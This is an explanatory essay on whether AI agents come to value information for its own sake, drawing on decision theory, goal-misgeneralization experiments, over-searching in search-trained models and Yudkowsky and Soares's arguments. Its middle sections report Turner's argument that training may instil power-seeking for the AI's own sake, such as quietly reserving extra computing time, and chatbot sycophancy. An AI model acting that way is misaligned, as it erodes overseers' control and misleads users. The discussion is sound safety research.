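# Whether capable agents acquire intrinsic drives to gather information

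## What it means to want information for its own sake

An information drive is a lasting tendency to seek information, and to make sacrifices for it, beyond what its expected use justifies. Human curiosity is a familiar example. People will spend an evening on trivia, and some will risk an electric shock to hear an answer. Other animals may share the trait. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes rhesus monkeys that give up juice to learn useless facts about the outcome of a gamble.

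Whether AI agents acquire an intrinsic drive to gather information is an open question in AI safety. Agents are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, such as programs that play video games or language models that carry out tasks using a browser and files. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the program acts by trial and error and an algorithm makes rewarded actions more likely. Almost any such agent has to find things out to do well. The dispute is over whether it comes to want information for its own sake, as people do, or gathers it only when it expects to use it. One view is that training towards goals will instil the drive, because knowledge helps with nearly everything. Another is that a capable agent will calculate how useful each piece of information is and value it only for that use. Others hold that the drive appears only where designers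 put it in.

### Ends, means and prices

Philosophers call a thing instrumentally valuable when it brings about something else of value, and finally valuable when it is valuable for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* gives the example of cash hidden in a mattress, which is instrumentally valuable because of what it can buy.

Many writers say "intrinsic" where they mean "final", but the two words can mean different things. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard, 2012) separates the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness from the contrast between ends and means. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) ties intrinsic value to a thing's internal properties, and final value to its being valuable as an end. For example, someone may want to know who her grandfather was without any further purpose. She values the knowledge as an end, but its value depends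 on her relation to him, and the same fact would mean nothing to a stranger. AI researchers also use "intrinsic" for a type of training signal, so "final" is the safer word for what an agent wants as an end. The question about agents is only whether they value knowledge this way, since whether it deserves to be so valued is a matter for ethics.

Researchers can measure how much an agent wants information for its own sake by offering it a fact and raising what it must give up to learn it until it declines. The agent might give up money, juice, points, time or computing power. They then subtract the expected benefit of the fact to the agent's later choices from the most it agreed to give up. If there is consistently a remainder across many offers, that remainder is the size of the drive.

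An agent that gives up more for information than the information's usefulness justifies may value information for its own sake, but this behavior alone does not establish that. The agent may have overestimated how useful the information would be, in which case it should stop giving up too much once it corrects the estimate. Or it may have learned to look before every choice and still do so where looking is pointless. A persistent habit of this kind fits the definition of an information drive, but it is doubtful that the agent values information as an end.

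### Three meanings of "curiosity"

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares complains in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people use "curiosity" to mean three different things without separating them: something enjoyable that we care about for its own sake, a drive that evolved in us because it produced useful behaviour, and the useful behaviour itself. Machines did not evolve as animals did, so a slightly different division suits them better.

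An observer can see curious behaviour, such as attending to surprises, opening unfamiliar doors and running small tests. A capable agent needs a good deal of it whatever its goals are. When the agent does these things because it expects better choices or rewards later, the behaviour is instrumental exploration. A reader's comment under Soares's essay describes the limiting case of an agent that has learned the optimal way to act under uncertainty. Such an agent might seem curious to a naive observer, but it "places zero intrinsic value on information" and would decline to investigate in some cases where the observer expected it to. Soares draws the distinction while arguing more broadly that an AI need not end up caring about knowledge at all.

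Caring about knowledge as an end is a preference, and it shows most clearly when the knowledge has no use. It may not require much sophistication. Nagel discusses the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who counts bees as curious although they have no concept of knowledge. On his account, a lost bee flies in loops because it is motivated by a question, roughly "where is the hive?", and it need not think of itself as coming to know the answer. Nagel disputes much of this, but her own theory also demands little of the animal. She takes surprise to work as a reward, and an animal can feel surprise without any reflective understanding of what knowing is. So even if machines lack a concept of knowledge, that is a weak reason to deny that they could have a drive to gather information.

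The feeling of curiosity is the urge to find something out and the pleasure of having done so. In people it often accompanies the behaviour and the preference, but not always. A historian may read a tedious parish register to the last page without feeling curious, because they need it for a chapter. Whether any machine feels anything is a much harder question, and we can't answer it by measuring how much a program gives up for information, since it could give up a great deal for useless facts and feel nothing.

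### What a look is worth

To say that an agent paid too much, one needs to know how much would have been right. The standard measure is the value of information, the expected gain in payoff from choosing after learning something instead of before. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for language-model assistants that must decide whether to ask a user another question. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent gives to each possible state of the world $\theta$, and let $U(\theta,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in that state. An agent that acts at once takes the best action on its present beliefs and can expect

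$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

If it asks question $q$ first, each possible answer $y$ changes its beliefs to $b_y$, and it then takes the best action for those beliefs. The value of the question is the average over answers, less what the agent could have had anyway:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

Subtracting the cost of asking gives the net value, and the agent should stop asking when no question has a positive one.

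The value of information is measured in units of payoff. Information gain, the reduction in an agent's uncertainty after an observation, is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The two measures can differ widely. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, a correct guess at an animal earned 1 unit and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so an answer that removes the same amount of uncertainty can be worth much more in the second task. It is worth nothing in either task if the agent would act the same way whatever the answer.

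Free information never makes a lone ideal decision-maker worse off in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof of this in 1967 in reply to a puzzle of A. J. Ayer's. Suppose a gambler can work out a horse's chance of winning from one fact about the race or from many. The puzzle is why the gambler should prefer the probability based on more facts, when each is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs the proof and traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

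The proof runs as follows. For each action $a$ and each possible answer $y$, let

$$w(a,y)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(y\mid\theta)\,U(\theta,a),$$

which is the share of the expected payoff that comes from cases where the answer is $y$ and the agent does $a$. An agent that looks can pick the best action separately for every answer. An agent that does not look has to pick one action for all of them. Hence

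$$\sum_y \max_a w(a,y)\;\ge\;\max_a \sum_y w(a,y),$$

since the agent that looks could always pick the same action every time and do exactly as well as the other. It does strictly better if some answer that it thinks possible would make its original choice no longer the best.

This result is about expected value, and a true answer can still mislead. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) gives the case of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so she would stay in. Then she learns that it is not raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes out, but it is windy and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had by staying in. Asking about the rain was still a good choice beforehand. She had a two-thirds chance of learning that it was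 dry, in which case she could expect 10 from going out, and a one-third chance of learning that it was raining, in which case she would stay in and get 8. That averages about 9.3, so asking raised her expected value by about 1.3 units.

David Blackwell's theorem from the early 1950s compares two sources of information. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one experiment is at least as good as another for every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and payoffs, exactly when adding noise to the first experiment's results can reproduce the second's. Enough noise makes any experiment uninformative, so Good's conclusion that any experiment is at least as good as none follows as a special case.

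The guarantee depends on the agent being both alone and ideal. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions behind Good's theorem: the information costs nothing, the agent's acts do not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its plans stay consistent over time, and its prior probabilities are well behaved. The guarantee can fail when other people are involved, as when announcing the outcome before trading leaves traders worse off. It can also fail if looking closes off an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) builds puzzles on this idea, in which an agent may travel back in time once but cannot change anything it has read about. In one puzzle, the agent needs to load a dragon's head onto a van, and looking at a photograph that may show the head still in the hall cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

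The possible answers must also be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Pettigrew imagines a hidden ball, equally likely to be red, yellow or blue, and a bet that costs £4 and pays £10 if the ball is yellow. This is a bad bet. Suppose the player will be told "red or yellow" if the ball is red or yellow, and "yellow or blue" if it is blue. If she updates only on the content of the message, she will think yellow has a 50% chance whichever message arrives, and will accept a bet that she expected to lose money on before the message.

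The most relevant exception for trained AI systems is that they are not ideal agents. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better data can worsen the results of a fixed decision rule that does not always choose the best action given the agent's beliefs. This can happen exactly when the rule's expected loss is not a concave function of those beliefs, which means that acting on some set of sharper beliefs produces larger losses, on average, than acting on the vaguer belief the agent started with. A real agent may therefore do better without some free information, and the value of an observation depends on how well the agent will use it.

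The theorem also implies that an experimenter can't detect an intrinsic drive for information just by seeing whether an agent accepts it when it's free. An ideal agent with no interest in knowledge for its own sake takes free information whenever it might help and has no reason to refuse it when it cannot. A test for the drive has to require the agent to give something up to get the information.

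### Two boxes

Suppose one of two boxes holds 10 units and the other is empty, with even odds, and an agent keeps whatever is in the box it picks. Picking without looking earns 5 on average. If the agent can first look to see which box is full, it earns 10, so the look is worth 5. Now suppose the agent has already locked in its choice, and nothing it learns can affect that choice or any later one. It can expect 5 whether or not it looks, so the look is worth 0. The look still resolves one bit of uncertainty, but the information it provides is now non-instrumental.

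Compare an agent that cares only about units with one that also values each bit at 2 units. The second will pay up to

$$\mathrm{VoI}+2\times\text{information gain}.$$

| Highest price for a look | Choice still open | Choice locked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that values only units | 5 | 0 |
| Agent that also values each bit at 2 units | 7 | 2 |

While the choice is open, both agents will give up anything less than 5 units to look, so an observer could not tell them apart. If looking takes 6 units, only the agent that values bits still looks, and it ends up with 4 units on average instead of the 5 it would have averaged by picking blind. Once the choice is locked, only that agent will give up even 1 unit to look. Likewise, if every choice in training is open and every look takes fewer than 5 units, both agents earn the same score, and training on that score favours neither.

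Changing the odds is another way to tell whether an agent wants information for its use or for its own sake. If the left box is 90% likely to be the full one, a blind pick earns 9 on average, so looking before the choice locks adds only 1. The look now yields about 0.47 bits, so the agent that values bits would pay roughly 1.9 before the choice locks and 0.9 afterwards. After the lock, the amount it would pay should still rise and fall with its uncertainty, while the other agent's stays at zero.

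The figure of 2 units per bit is stipulated, and a real drive might well value some bits more than others. Pettigrew discusses a similar exchange rate between practical payoff and what he calls epistemic value, which he measures by the accuracy of beliefs instead of by bits. He also allows some questions to matter more than others. A person may prefer a slightly better grasp of the nature of reality to an exact count of the blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn. The number of bits is also a poor guide to human interest. Nagel repeats the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's point that a television showing random static delivers an enormous number of bits but is boring to watch. An agent could have a strong drive for some kinds of information and still give up nothing in the two-box game because the boxes don't interest it, so one refusal there would not show that it has no drive at all.

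### Where "intrinsic" motivation may sit

When AI researchers call an agent intrinsically motivated, they are often describing how they trained it. An intrinsic reward is a training signal computed from the agent's own learning or surprise rather than from its success at a task. Designers add such rewards to get an agent to explore, for example, a maze where points are scarce. The reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the agent, and developers can switch it off when training ends.

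A trained agent's preferences show in what it chooses when it no longer gets a bonus for exploring. Suppose a program earned extra reward throughout training for entering rooms that surprised it. It may have learned the layout of the maze and now head straight for the exit, it may have picked up a habit of trying every door on the left, or it may now give up points to see a new room that leads nowhere. The same bonus could produce any of these behaviors, and only the last looks like a preference for information, so a bonus in training is only a reason to test for that preference.

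Nagel's account does not address this gap between an agent's reward and what the agent wants. She follows the field's convention that "reward in RL is definitive of the agent's goal", where RL is reinforcement learning. This is harmless as a definition of the task, but it needs evidence as a claim about what the finished agent wants. Nagel's own theory of animals suggests why. She holds that the brain detects surprise and that surprise acts as the reward, yet curiosity aims at knowledge. If a reward signal can differ from the aim of the behaviour it produces in an animal, designers should not assume that the two coincide in a program.

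It is also unsafe to infer that an agent has no intrinsic drive for information because its training included no bonus for gathering it. Nagel calls AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, completely incurious because its only rewards were +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero shows that an agent can gain superhuman knowledge without being rewarded for learning. But Nagel's judgment about its motives rests on the reward function, and chess could hardly have tested that judgment, since both players see the whole board and there is no hidden information that AlphaZero could give something up to see.

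Language models also describe themselves, and a model may say that it is fascinated by octopuses or that it has no desires. It learned to write from the text of people who do feel curiosity, and developers often train it further on how to describe itself, so it could make either statement whatever its preferences are. Soares makes a related point in an aside: an AI may be good at predicting how people talk about emotions without those emotions driving anything it does. The claim of fascination can at least be tested by having the same model play the two-box game and seeing whether it will give up one unit to look after its choice is locked.

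## The case that agents will come to value information itself

Most jobs people give AI agents involve finding information. A program that repairs software has to read the code, and one that books travel has to check timetables. Training that rewards the finished job also strengthens whatever computations inside the agent found the information. Those computations might amount to a general liking for information, which the agent would still have when the information is of no use to it.

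The nearest published argument concerns power, in the sense of an ability to achieve a wide range of goals through resources, access or freedom from interference. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks agents may come to prefer power for its own sake, on top of seeking it as a means to other things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
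2. Doing so will reinforce behaviours that complete tasks, and those behaviours will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking over and over.
6. There is a decent chance that the circuits which training strengthens will give priority to power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

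On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Turner concludes that there is "a decent chance" the AI will seek power for itself when it can. The version on his own website uses "likely" instead. The weaker wording is easier to defend because the first five premises describe fairly ordinary training, and nearly all the doubt is about the sixth.

Turner does not apply the argument to information himself. Doing so requires replacing "seeking power" with "finding things out" throughout. The third premise then becomes more secure, since tasks that need no extra resources often still need some information. The sixth premise has to change more. Turner contrasts power for the AI with power for its user, but an agent that looks something up for a user also gains the knowledge itself. For information, the contrast is between looking something up when the answer might help and looking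 it up whether or not it might help.

Turner also makes two predictions, which he admits are imprecise, about systems built within three years. He expects agents to be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. He also expects them to seek power in unfamiliar situations in ways that do not seem part of any larger plan, such as habitually reserving a little more computing time than they need. The matching predictions for information would be that agents readily learn to gather more of it, and that in unfamiliar situations they open files that their plans do not require.

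One reply to Turner is that a sensible agent would do such things even without an intrinsic drive. Spare computing time and reading one more file are like insurance, usually unnecessary but occasionally very useful. A few looks that turn out to be useless are therefore much weaker evidence of a drive than paying to look in the two-box game when the choice is locked.

### A general taste or a conditional habit

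Many computations could produce the same successful search. One agent might look only when the answer could improve its choice enough to make looking worthwhile, while another might look without weighing the benefit. If every look in training is worthwhile, both agents earn the same reward, as in the two-box game. The outcome then depends on which computation is easier for the training process to find.

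Two arguments in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) give reason to expect agents to value information even when it can't affect their decisions. The first is that, as a rule of thumb, agents are more likely to learn goals that consistently correlate with reward, such as acquiring resources, which many real tasks require. The second is that training may favour goals with fewer restrictions because they are simpler to represent. "Follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions in English", and by the same reasoning "find things out" may be simpler than "find things out when the answer could change what I do".

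The appeal to simplicity is weaker for agents that plan than for agents that act largely on habit. A planning agent already predicts the results of its actions, so it needs little extra machinery to recognize when gathering information won't be useful.

Experiments with simple game-playing agents show that training can leave an agent collecting more of a useful item than it can use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes of keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward.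 Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result with shields. An agent collects apples while monsters attack it, and a shield destroys a monster that runs into it. Agents trained only on 25-step games went on collecting shields in longer games, and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games. The fault disappeared in agents trained on 100-step games, because those games included stretches with no monsters left.

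These experiments support the claim that repeated reinforcement can produce a tendency that outlasts its usefulness. However, they involved keys and shields rather than information, and neither shows that the agent valued these objects as ends. A reflex to move towards any visible key would explain much of the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because it succeeded at this more often than at opening chests. Agents also succeed at finding things out more often than at finishing tasks, since an agent may run dozens of searches for every task it finishes.

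### When looking has a price

A wasteful taste should be hardest to keep when training makes the agent pay for it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result about how much waste can survive. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and pursuing the wrong goal costs something in only a fraction $\alpha$ of training situations. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses nothing in the other situations and at most 1 in these, so on average it falls short of the best possible score by at most $\alpha$. Real training stops somewhat short of the best score, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. If

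$$\alpha\le\varepsilon,$$

then an agent with the wrong goal can pass as fully trained.

The same reasoning applies to looking. If a pointless look loses the agent $c$ and it takes one in a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks, its average loss is $\alpha c$ per task. With $c = 0.02$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is 0.002, which training could easily miss. A tendency to value information itself would therefore have the best chance of surviving where each look causes only a small loss, such as opening a file or running a search. The theorem shows only that such an agent could pass, not how likely training is to produce one.

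In experiments, considerable waste sometimes survived training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the key mazes, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rest. With ordinary training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until roughly 10% of the levels penalised it. In another maze, where the agent had to tell cheese from the dish it usually sat on, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that varying 2% of levels largely stopped an agent from running to the end of a course instead of to the coin it was meant to collect. So some wasteful tendencies survive a small penalty, but training usually removes them if they clearly reduce reward in a modest number of cases.

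Language models that use search engines provide evidence on whether agents come to value information itself. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward that depended only on its final answer. By step 50, the model almost never answered without searching. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. Meanwhile, the proportion of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so it needed search less. *LightSearcher* (2025) also reports that training that prioritizes accuracy leads to redundant searching.

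Training did not penalize those models for searching, so always searching worked as well as any more selective rule. When Tang and colleagues added a flat penalty for every search, the model searched much less and its accuracy fell, apparently because it gave up searches it needed. They then tried a targeted penalty, which applied to any search on questions the model could answer unaided and, on other questions, only to searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt had needed. With this penalty, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy across seven sets of questions. The most accurate competing method averaged 2.19 searches and 49.8% accuracy.

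These results count against the idea that training models to answer questions gives them a deep taste for information that later training can't easily change. But the models were small, and better reasoning alone doesn't seem to stop unnecessary searching. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the problem is particularly pronounced in models that reason at length before answering.

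### The comparison with sycophancy

Turner supports his argument by comparing power-seeking with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and echo their opinions. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement. Turner hypothesizes that this training strengthens the computations that produce agreement, so the chatbot agrees with people even when they would be better off with a correction.

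The comparison with sycophancy makes it more plausible that training can instil a broad tendency that nobody asked for. It gives less support to the claim that an agent will come to value a means as an end. Flattery earned a higher score in training because the people giving the scores liked it, but gathering useless information earns nothing extra if the score depends only on the answer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* distinguishes unwanted goals that arise because the reward consistently favours the wrong behaviour from those that arise because something merely happens to accompany reward. Sycophancy is the first kind, while a taste for information that grew out of useful searches would be the second.

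Some developers do reward searching directly, and there the comparison is closer. *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes a bonus for each use of a search tool, on the grounds that an agent may have to word a query several ways before it finds the right document. If $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for the answer and $N$ the number of tool calls, the bonus is

$$\min(0.005N,\;0.15)\times R_{\text{acc}}.$$

A fully correct answer earns 0.9, so each of the first 30 calls adds 0.0045 to the score, whether or not it helped. A wrong answer earns no bonus. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists other methods that reward extra searches or repeated attempts. An agent that searched too much after such training would resemble a flattering chatbot, but its developers would have rewarded the tendency directly, so it would be poor evidence that agents acquire the drive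 from tasks alone.

### When usefulness is too hard to compute

Valuing information for its own sake could also be a good substitute for calculating its usefulness when that calculation is impossible. An agent may be able to work out the value of information for its current task, but it can't do so for a fact that might matter next year in a task nobody has thought of yet. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) calls the problem of knowing which tasks are worth exploring "ill-defined" for a truly autonomous system, and discusses designs that assume agents will face unknown tasks in the future.

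Suppose learning a certain kind of fact uses 1 unit of an agent's resources, and one in fifty such facts later saves the agent 100 units in a way it could not have foreseen. Each fact is then worth 2 units on average. An agent that counts only foreseeable uses will value the fact at 0 and decline to learn it. An agent with a built-in liking for such facts, worth 2 units each, will learn it and gain a net 1 unit on average, even if it never works out why such facts are useful.

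In this example, the agent likes the facts exactly as much as their average usefulness justifies, so it does not yet have an information drive. It would have one if the liking persisted after the facts stopped being useful, or when the agent could tell that a particular fact would never help. The difficulty of calculating each fact's usefulness therefore explains why a general liking might arise, but something else must explain why it would last once it stopped being useful.

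Evolution seems to have relied on such tastes in animals. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy things like eating instead of caring only about having descendants. In their model, a creature decides whether to eat some food. Reproducing is worth 1 unit to it and eating is worth $y$ in itself. It estimates that eating will change its chance of reproducing by $\delta$, and it eats when

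$$y+\delta>0.$$

An agent whose estimates are always right is fittest when $y$ is zero. If its estimates are flawed, some other value is almost always better. Mutation can produce a taste for carrots far more easily than a built-in understanding of vitamin A. The same reasoning could explain why some monkeys give up juice for information they cannot use, though Samuelson and Swinkels write about food and sex, not curiosity.

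Their model also suggests that the case for such a taste weakens as understanding improves, because the best taste makes up only for the part of an action's value that the creature fails to understand. An AI agent that could foresee most uses of a fact would need only a small general liking for information to account for the rest.

Machine training also lacks one of evolution's main constraints, which is that genes cannot pass on most of what a parent has learned. A comment under Soares's essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* gives play as an example: a kitten has to practise pouncing because it cannot inherit an adult cat's brain, but a robot cat could start with a copy of a trained one. Training can build knowledge directly into a network, including knowledge of when information is worth gathering, so it has less need of an intrinsic drive as a crude substitute.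 It may still produce such a drive where the usefulness of a fact is remote, as it often is in scientific research.

### Becoming capable in the first place

Soares argues that a capable mind need not be curious, because planning can do for it what curiosity does for people. A commenter on his essay accepts this for a superintelligent mind and asks, "but how do you get there?", since a beginner does not know enough to plan its own education. The commenter expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives supplement the reward and let a system improve through free play.

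*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which pursuing learning for its own sake helped a robot learn a task. Engineers wanted the robot to learn to move a ball, but rewarding it only for moving the ball would not have worked. Instead, the robot set its own goals, such as moving its hand in some direction, pushing a joystick or shifting a toy crane. It spent its time on the goals where it was improving fastest, whether or not they involved the ball. Within a few hours, it had also learned to move the ball.

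The experiment shows that a drive to learn can be useful to a beginner, but not that training for a goal creates one, since the engineers programmed the robot's interest in its own progress. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, likewise thinks that a system that starts from nothing needs a curiosity drive early in training, but that developers could probably switch it off later (*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*). By then the system would have learned that looking for surprises is a good way to achieve goals such as inventing a better solar cell, and would do it for that reason.

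Many of today's agents are built on language models, which absorb an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals. People have therefore already done much of the exploring that a beginner would need curiosity for. If such an agent has a drive to gather information, the drive may come from the writing of curious people, or from later training in which gathering information took little effort and usually helped.

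## The case that agents will only calculate what information is worth

The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligent AI, one that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, would learn a great deal about the world without valuing knowledge for its own sake. They explain why in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

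Soares had already made the basic point in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* by comparing curiosity with the fear of death. An AI that fetches coffee has to survive the trip, but it can do so without fearing death, by working out that being hit by a truck would stop it from delivering the coffee and rejecting any plan that involves walking in front of one. Similarly, it can notice that something surprised it and investigate until it can explain it, because explanations help it get things done. Soares does not rule out that an AI will develop something like a drive, but he argues that the need for curious behaviour does not show that it will.

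### A false choice

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can estimate the value of information and investigate whatever is worth the trouble, without delighting in discovery. They see a false dilemma in the common argument that an AI will be curious because a mind without that delight would have no interest in learning and would miss facts it badly needed.

An obvious objection is that the value of some discoveries can't be estimated in advance, as when someone digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people don't investigate at random. A strange squawking from the bathroom makes us very curious and a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, but nobody wakes up curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution shaped these reactions according to what tended to be useful. Another kind of mind could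 study past cases in which an odd fact turned out to be useful, generalize from them, and adopt a policy. It might always investigate squawking, investigate discoloured ground only when that takes little effort, and revise both rules as results come in.

This reply answers part of the argument that a general liking for facts can replace a calculation nobody can do. In the earlier example, facts that took 1 unit to learn were worth 2 on average, because one in fifty had a valuable use that the agent could not foresee. An agent that kept records would discover this and learn such facts, as would an agent with a built-in liking for them. If the world changed so that only one fact in two hundred had such a use, each would be worth half a unit on average. The record-keeping agent would then stop learning them, while the other would continue even though each fact took more to learn than it was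 worth.

However, an agent needs records to estimate how often seemingly useless facts pay off. Somebody must have learned many such facts and waited to see which ones became useful before anyone could know that one in fifty does. A superintelligence could draw on human history for this, but an agent in an unfamiliar setting without such a history would have to guess.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that human curiosity is especially good at leading people to useful information. For a long time people were satisfied that Thor caused lightning, and students today often find the real explanation dull, although it is far more useful. Our sense of wonder is much older than science and has had no time to adapt to it. A mind that estimated the usefulness of information directly could start studying meteorology as soon as doing so became useful.

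### Exploring, then stopping

An agent that only calculates what information is worth can look as though it loves novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and cannot work out in advance which recipe is best. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them on cheesecakes, never trying the same kind twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would switch all at once to the best recipe it had found. It would eat that until the end of time, knowing that a human would find this boring but not caring.

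A small version of the problem shows why the switch is so abrupt. Suppose the tastiness of an untried cheesecake is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best kind so far scores $x$, and $n$ meals remain after this one. A new kind scores one half on average, so trying it loses $x-\tfrac12$ at this meal. It improves each later meal by $(1-x)^2/2$ on average, since the eater will adopt it only if it is better. Another trial is worthwhile when

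$$\frac{n(1-x)^2}{2}>x-\frac12.$$

With 10 meals left after this one, the eater should settle for a cheesecake that scores about 0.77. With 1,000 left it should hold out for 0.97, and with a million for 0.999. Since the best score so far, $x$, never falls and the number of meals left, $n$, never rises, an eater that has settled has no reason to start exploring again.

If the eater also gets an extra $c$ units of satisfaction from each new kind, whatever it tastes like, the left-hand side grows by $c$. The right-hand side cannot exceed one half, so an eater that values novelty at more than half a unit never settles. A long period of exploration is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent has a drive.

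Programs can show both patterns. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) gave a learning program 100 levers, one of which paid a reward. When they added a bonus based on the number of different levers it had tried, the bonus levelled off as new levers ran out, and the program settled on the lever that paid. When they rewarded variety in its last ten pulls, the program kept alternating between that lever and useless ones, so it earned less real reward. The second program behaved like the eater that never settles, but it was still receiving its bonus, so the experiment does not show what it would have done without one.

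An agent that only calculates what information is worth can also stay permanently ignorant. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed and can eat there for a guaranteed reward of 21, or give up 5 to crawl to a nearby bush that has better food 10% of the time. If it cares enough about immediate reward, its best policy is to eat the weed and never find out whether the bush has better food.

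### Why animals may need curiosity more than machines do

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern reaches a similar conclusion from the conditions under which animals and machines learn. Gwern argues that curiosity is useful, and emerges, only when several conditions are all met. An animal's surroundings must be too unpredictable for instinct to handle, but not so unpredictable that learning about them is useless. The animal must be able to act on what it learns, which is why plants are never curious and herbivores are not very curious. It must also remember what it finds and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of finding it, so the young are more curious than the old.

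Machines can escape much of this. Gwern posted a version of this argument under Soares's essay, including the earlier example of the kitten and the robot cat. Besides copying a trained network, robots that share a network can pool their experience, so that when one falls into the ditch, all of them learn about it. They can also practise in simulation. Recordings of people can help them avoid mistakes that somebody has already filmed, and Gwern guesses that these recordings include hundreds of thousands of years of video of things like idiotic stunts.

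A large group of machines can explore without any member trying to learn anything. In posterior sampling, each agent picks one hypothesis at random, with better-supported hypotheses more likely to be picked, and acts as if it were certainly true. Gwern remarks that such agents would seem more like fanatics than curious minds. Suppose 100 delivery robots can take either of two routes, and the evidence so far suggests a 10% chance that the river road is faster. About ten robots will take the river road, each acting as if it were certainly the faster route. The group's pooled journey times then show all the robots which route is faster.

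The argument works best for general facts about the world. Copied weights do not contain the details of a particular job, such as a bug in one company's software or a file that somebody changed this morning. An agent that works on one job for hours meets Gwern's conditions again, because the job is unpredictable, the agent can remember and act on what it finds, and it has time to benefit, so it will have to explore. Gwern would accept this, but expects such an agent to learn to explore so efficiently that it places no intrinsic value on information.

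That expectation assumes that agents learn the capabilities that help them maximise reward and no others, which is only roughly true of real training. The maze agents that collected more keys than they could use are a counterexample. Agents that learn from recordings of people could also pick up those people's curiosity, as could agents that learn from human writing.

### What exact calculation costs

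Working out what information is worth can be extremely hard. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, studied how to choose among expensive observations such as medical tests or sensor readings. They found efficient exact methods for chains, in which each quantity depends directly only on its neighbours, like successive readings from one thermometer. As far as computer scientists know, no such method exists for slightly richer models. Even when one hidden cause, such as a disease, produces several separate symptoms, evaluating a set of observations is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. Choosing the best observations is harder still, and Krause and Guestrin call it "wildly intractable".

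Even a rough estimate of what information is worth can be hard to guarantee. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) studies how much an agent making decisions in several stages would gain from knowing the outcomes of chance events in advance. It shows that an algorithm for calculating this gain would also solve the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. So no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer better than about 63% of the true value, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

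These results rule out a mind that always calculates exactly, but they don't favour curiosity. They concern the worst cases, which a curious mind doesn't solve either. Every real agent has to use shortcuts. The two views differ on whether the agent would drop a shortcut on learning that it no longer worked.

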